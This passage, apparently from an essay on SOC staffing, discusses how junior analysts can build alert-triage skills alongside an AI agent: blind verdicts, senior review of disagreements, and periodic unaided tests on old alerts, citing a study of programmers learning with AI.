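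Supervised practice could take less of senior analysts' time if juniors recorded their verdict before seeing the agent's. A senior analyst would review the cases where the two disagreed and a few where they agreed, since both could be wrong. Juniors would get feedback even on some of the alerts they had closed.

Whichever of these a team tries, it needs to test juniors without the agent, because their daily output won't show what they have learned. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025 and likewise argues that two programmers can produce identical work with AI while one learns from it and the other lets it do the practice. The results are consistent with the idea that supervised contests that ban AI can distinguish the two. A SOC could give each new analyst a set of old alerts to investigate unaided every six months.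 It should give the same alerts to its current analysts soon, while it still employs people who learned triage by hand and can set a benchmark.
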